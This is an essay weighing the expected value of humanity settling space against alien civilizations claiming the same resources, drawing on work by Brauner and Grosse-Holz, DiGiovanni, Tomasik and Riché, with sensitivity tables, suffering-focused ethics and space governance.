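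Staying at home would be better only if the expected loss from war and threats exceeded 0.7 of the value of a fully successful expansion. A 1% chance of a suffering catastrophe would be enough if the catastrophe were more than 70 times as bad as full success is good, because 0.01 × 70 = 0.7. L should include only the losses that expansion adds, and the harm from replacement civilizations fighting one another should be counted in w.

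The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Changed to | Value of expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that others would take | 60% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Share that others would take | 60% | 100% | 0.5 |
| Value of others' use | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Value of others' use | 0.5 | −1 | 1.6 |
| Value of humanity's use | 1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Value of humanity's use | 1 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Catastrophe with a 1% chance | None | 10 times as bad as success is good | 0.6 |
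| Catastrophe with a 1% chance | None | 1,000 times as bad as success is good | −9.3 |

Changing the share of resources that others would take cannot by itself make the expected value of expansion negative. The value becomes negative if others' use is worth more than 1.67 times humanity's, or if humanity's own use is worth less than 0.3. A catastrophe can outweigh everything else even at a low probability, because its severity has no upper limit. Astronomy can help estimate only the share that others would take, which is one of the least influential inputs.

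### What humanity would do with the resources

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, ask whether preventing human extinction is good. They treat this as nearly the same question as whether human settlement of space would be good, since most of the people who might ever live would live there.

The analysis begins by extrapolating from the present. Most people seem to find their lives worth living, most farmed animals probably have bad lives, and wild animals may too. In the model, spreading this mixture to other planets is good if each being counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but bad if each counts in proportion to the square root of that number, which gives small animals much more weight relative to humans. The choice of how to weight animals such as insects and fish can therefore reverse the sign of u.

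In their main argument, Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider three things future agents might want: what we would want after careful reflection, something unrelated, or the exact opposite. They think the opposite is very unlikely because there are so many possible things to want. Even a paperclip maximizer has no particular aversion to flourishing lives. If they are right, powerful agents would deliberately create good things far more often than bad ones, and most harm would be a side effect, as in factory farming. They conclude that human settlement would be good on most views that add up welfare, but not on views that give strong priority to preventing suffering.

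Anthony DiGiovanni criticized this conclusion in 2021 because he doubts that the side effects would be small. He notes that someone who predicted in 1921 that moral progress would prevent any large increase in human-caused suffering would have been badly wrong, because factory farming followed. He also points out that many people think a good future needs many things at once, such as freedom, variety and real relationships, while intense pain is bad on its own. If they are right, a future that lacks some of these things would contain little that is good and possibly a lot that is bad. This objection does not assume that suffering counts for more than happiness.

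Tomasik thinks there is about a 70% chance that settlement would cause more suffering than it prevents. Life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, so a civilization that used the rest could run vastly more minds, and he expects total suffering to grow with the number of minds unless suffering is exceedingly rare. In *Tobias Baumann on Space Colonization and Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Baumann similarly says that even if only the present forms of suffering continued, expansion could multiply them by a million or a billion.

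Expansion might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere, for example among animals on other planets. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a rough guess at the size of this effect:

- There is a 20% chance that the universe already contains beings whose welfare we would care about.
- In that case, future agents would spend 25% of their altruistic resources on relieving suffering.
- They would spend 40 times as much on altruism as on deliberately doing the opposite.

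These guesses imply that about 5% of the relevant resources would relieve suffering and 2.5% would create it. DiGiovanni accepts the other guesses but thinks the ratio of 40 to 1 should be at most 10 to 1. At 10 to 1, 4.5% would relieve suffering and 10% would create it. The two amounts are equal at a ratio of about 20 to 1. There is no evidence that could show whether 10 to 1 or 40 to 1 is closer to the truth.

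### How much others would take

In Hanson and colleagues' model, expanding civilizations arise close enough together that others would eventually take nearly everything humanity left unclaimed. Riché (2025), in *Other civilizations would recover 84% of our cosmic resources*, bases his best guess of 84% on Cook's simulations. His more cautious figure of 64% comes from Finnveden's 2019 estimate that 36% of the resources humanity could take would otherwise be lost.

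Both figures require some form of evidential decision theory. Riché uses a weak form, in which humanity's choice is evidence only about the choices of exact copies of humanity elsewhere in a vast universe. He finds that others would recover little under pure causal decision theory.

An invented example shows why the theories differ so much. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty apart from humanity or crowded. In the empty universe, humanity can take 100 units of resources that nobody else would ever use. In the crowded one, humanity can take ten units, but others would take nine of them if we didn't. The crowded universe also contains 50 exact copies of humanity, including us, all too far apart to meet.

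A causal decision-maker expects expansion to bring 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55 units, of which others would have recovered 4.5, or 8%. An evidential decision-maker, who treats the choice as one that all 50 copies of humanity make together, expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 × 10 = 300 units, of which others would have recovered 225, or 75%. The crowded universe gets more weight in the second calculation because more copies live there.

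Riché lists reasons his estimates might be too low. Earth could produce another technological species in the one or two billion years he expects it to stay habitable. The share also rises if humanity's choices are evidence about civilizations that merely resemble it. But some resources might decay before a later civilization reached them.

He also suggests that someone undecided between the two theories should act on the evidential one, because the copies multiply the stakes. This step is doubtful, because the same rule could favor any theory that implies higher stakes, even if there were little reason to believe it.

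In the example above, expansion is worth 0.58 if others would take 84% of the resources, 0.68 if they would take 64%, and nearly 1 if they would take almost nothing. The dispute about decision theory therefore matters much less to someone who thinks humanity's use is twice as good as others' than to someone who thinks the two are equally good. In the second case, w is 1, and expansion is worth 0.16 if others would take 84% and nearly 1 if they would take almost nothing.

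### How others would use it

Riché starts from the mediocrity principle, which holds that humanity is probably a typical civilization unless there is a reason to think otherwise. If so, other civilizations would use resources about as well as humanity would. When a commenter suggested that letting another civilization take over is much like releasing an AI with the wrong goals, Riché replied that alien civilizations also have a chance of giving their AI good goals.

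Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect others to do worse by human standards, because what people would value after reflection probably depends partly on human culture and the human brain. Tomasik agrees that humans may be more compassionate than the average civilization, since they seem to have much more empathy than the average animal on Earth. But he adds that people will naturally prefer the morals they grew up with. He also thinks human expansion might be worse in one respect, because human descendants would tend to simulate minds like their own, which are more likely to be able to suffer than those random aliens would simulate.

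Whether expanding is better than leaving the resources to others depends partly on whose values count. A commenter on *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards* says that if moral truths exist independently of anyone's opinion, what matters is which civilization finds and follows them. If they don't, the commenter says, a person who values something only because humans value it should, to be impartial, also value what aliens value.

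*Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* gives odds that favour humans over aliens if humans build a superintelligent AI with the goals people would ideally want. Humans would then almost certainly create a utopia. Aliens with superintelligent AI would have about a 43% chance of creating a "pretty good" future, a 2% chance of a utopia and a 5% chance of a mild dystopia. If the human-built AI had other goals, the odds imply a 90% chance of a mediocre future without consciousness. The author calls the figures off-the-cuff. They suggest that the choice between humans and aliens may matter less than whether humans keep control of their own technology.

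Buhler (2023), in *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*, argues that researchers could narrow down what expanding aliens are likely to want, and that this should be no harder than modelling how they spread, though he knows of nobody working on it. The answer would affect L as well as w, because aliens who care more about suffering would be less likely to cause it in a conflict. A commenter objects that by the time humanity meets aliens, its own superintelligent AI would be much better at predicting their values. This is a good reason to postpone planning for the meeting, but it does not help people who must decide about expansion before such an AI exists.

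Some writers argue that humanity's survival matters little for the far future because aliens probably exist. Guttman (2022), in *Alien counterfactuals*, replies that the average quality of the civilizations also matters. In the formula, expansion is still worth u − w even if others would otherwise take everything.

### Optimists and pessimists

Brauner and Grosse-Holz show that the replacement argument changes the minds of pessimists more than those of optimists. They assume that people rank possible futures in the same order even if they disagree about which are good overall, and that a nonhuman future would have a lower ratio of good to bad than a human one.

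In the following example, each future contains ten units of good and bad things in total. The ratio of good to bad is half as high in the nonhuman future as in the human one, and others would take 60% of the resources.

| Good and bad in a human future | Value of human settlement | Value of nonhuman settlement | Value of expanding, given the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 good, 2 bad | 6.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
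| 6 good, 4 bad | 2.0 | −1.4 | 2.9 |
| 3.3 good, 6.7 bad | −3.3 | −6.0 | 0.3 |

The confident optimist becomes less enthusiastic about expansion, the mild optimist becomes more enthusiastic, and the pessimist comes to favor it. The pessimist's change depends on how much the nonhuman civilization creates that humans would care about. A civilization with entirely alien interests might produce little suffering as well as little happiness. If its future contained only five units of good and bad, expansion would be worth −1.5 to the pessimist.

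DiGiovanni argues that someone who expects human settlement to be bad should still prefer it only if others' settlement would be more than 1/p times as bad, where p is the share of the resources that others would otherwise take. If they would take 60%, their settlement must be more than 1.67 times as bad. He thinks the evidence is too weak to show that it would be that much worse, since humans are the only known example of a species that might settle space. Aliens who arrived billions of years later could reach less territory, so p should be lower than the chance that they come.

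Tomasik worked through a similar case in which human values would cause 0.5 units of suffering in space and random aliens would cause 1. Human settlement then reduces expected suffering if the chance that aliens would otherwise settle the same space is above 50%. But human values might not control the settlement, because competition could distort them or an AI with other goals could replace humanity. If there is a 50% chance of this, and the result is as bad as alien settlement, the expected suffering from human settlement is 0.75 and the threshold rises to 75%. If an AI of this kind would cause twice as much suffering as the aliens, and aliens were as likely as humans to build one, the threshold would be 83%.

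Tomasik doubts that anyone can be more than 75% confident that aliens would come. Riché's best guess of 84% is higher than that, but his cautious estimate is 64%. The reasoning behind both figures also gives humanity a reason to stay at home. If humanity's choice is evidence about what other civilizations do, staying at home makes it slightly more likely that they stay too. Tomasik considers this effect weak.

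### How the verdict depends on ethics

Totalists judge a future by its total happiness minus its total suffering. People with suffering-focused views give suffering more weight, and some think that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. DiGiovanni defends such views partly because the alternative has an uncomfortable implication. If enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, then a world with many people in torment and a vast number whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a large utopia.

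A single number for the value of others' use may not show how much suffering that use creates, which matters most on a suffering-focused view. Suppose humanity would create 1.1 units of happiness and 0.1 of suffering from each unit of resources, for a net value of 1. Others' use could have a net value of 0.5 with 0.6 of happiness and 0.1 of suffering, or with 0.8 of happiness and 0.3 of suffering. The table gives the value of expansion, before losses, if others would otherwise take 60% of the resources.

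| Weight on each unit of suffering | Others are less happy | Others cause more suffering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (totalist) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 1.42 |
| 25 | −0.26 | 2.62 |
| Only suffering counts | −0.04 | 0.08 |

A totalist sees no difference between the two cases. For someone who counts only suffering, expansion is bad if nobody else would come, since any expansion that causes suffering is then worse than an empty universe. It is good in the other case, because staying at home would leave 60% of the resources to a civilization that causes three times as much suffering. Suffering-focused ethics alone therefore does not settle the question. Someone who gives suffering a weight of 10 would still find human settlement slightly better than an empty universe, because 1.1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0.1.

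Kovic takes a weaker suffering-focused position. He thinks the harm from settlement could be orders of magnitude greater than all the good humanity could achieve, so he wants to reduce the risks first.

### What war and threats would cost

If Millidge is right that defenders have the advantage between galaxies, war is likely to be a small part of L. In the earlier example of two frontiers, the contested band was about 1.5% of a civilization's territory. Losing all of it would reduce the value of expansion from 0.7 to about 0.685.

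Defence dominance also means that whoever settles a region keeps it almost permanently. Suppose instead that attackers have the advantage, and that there is a 50% chance that another civilization eventually conquers humanity's territory and uses it half as well. Expansion is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.45, even if the conquest destroys nothing.

Strong defences do not protect against extortion, because a threatener can create suffering in its own territory. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such threats to use few resources, since uncooperative behaviour leaves everyone worse off. But even a small share can make expansion harmful. If expansion led others to use 0.5% of the resources to create suffering 200 times as bad as ordinary use is good, the loss would be 1, and expansion would be worth −0.3. Compassion makes humanity's own use of resources valuable, but it also makes humanity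 a better target for threats, so u and L may rise together.

Expansion can also go badly without an enemy. According to *Risks from bad space governance*, groups that cannot coordinate might waste resources racing each other to the frontier. They might also miss projects that need everyone's agreement, such as postponing most computation until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy.

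*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* describes a worse danger, a catastrophe that spreads through the whole galaxy, such as the release of hostile self-replicating machines. If each of 100,000 independent settlements had a one-in-a-million chance of starting one each century, the galaxy would face a risk of about 10% per century and about 63% over a thousand years. Civilizations that would otherwise settle the same places might run the same risk, so expansion adds the full loss only where nobody else would settle.

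### Whether to expand

Whether humanity should expand depends mainly on the sign of u, the chance of an extreme catastrophe, and how much weight suffering gets. No evidence settles any of the three. Naudé thinks the possibility of expanding aliens is a reason to develop AI faster, keep the economy growing until humanity can settle the galaxy, and study the absence of visible aliens more seriously. But if rivals are as distant as Hanson and colleagues expect, humanity would lose almost no territory to them by waiting a thousand years, so hurrying is worthwhile only if it does not make a bad outcome much more likely.

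Torres recommends delay, but *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replies that such arguments could prevent human flourishing in space. Delay would also let wiser people decide later. Brauner and Grosse-Holz find this benefit smaller than it seems. In their invented example, four equally likely futures are worth −100, −10, −5 and 100, for an average of −3.75. If good decision-makers controlled the future worth −10, they would choose not to expand, and the average would rise to −1.25. But indifferent decision-makers control the future worth −100 and would expand anyway, so the option to stop would not prevent the worst outcome.

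In *Thoughts on space colonisation*, Baumann (2020) doubts that large-scale settlement is likely. He compares space to Antarctica rather than the Americas because other planets are so harsh. He does not consider small colonies an s-risk, and worries more about the technical ability to create suffering than about the size of the population.

### Making meetings go better

People who disagree about expansion can agree on how to make it less dangerous. Suppose expansion carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe 70 times as bad as success is good, and that this risk exactly cancels its expected benefits. Making expansion more likely then has no expected value, but halving the chance of catastrophe raises the expected value of expansion from zero to 0.35 times the value of success. Riché calculates that if others would recover 84% of the resources and use them equally well, ensuring that a human civilization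 exists in space is 84% less important than improving the one that would exist.

Tomasik doubts that opponents could stop expansion without extreme measures, because those who keep developing the technology will eventually hold most of the power and will tend to want to settle space. He therefore proposes a bargain in which people worried about suffering accept expansion in return for safeguards, such as rules against spreading wild animals or simulating minds in pain. He compares this to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of that game, the most successful strategies were never the first to defect. DiGiovanni also rejects any attempt to make extinction more likely, partly because it would discredit concern for suffering.

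Such a bargain needs institutions. Baumann argues in *Space governance is important, tractable and neglected* that people who care about the far future should work on rules for space now. Peppiatt's proposed ban on irreversible steps exempts settlement within the solar system, because he thinks governments could regulate it more reliably. This exemption would give people a place to test agreements on weapons and on the treatment of artificial minds while signals between the parties still take only a few hours.
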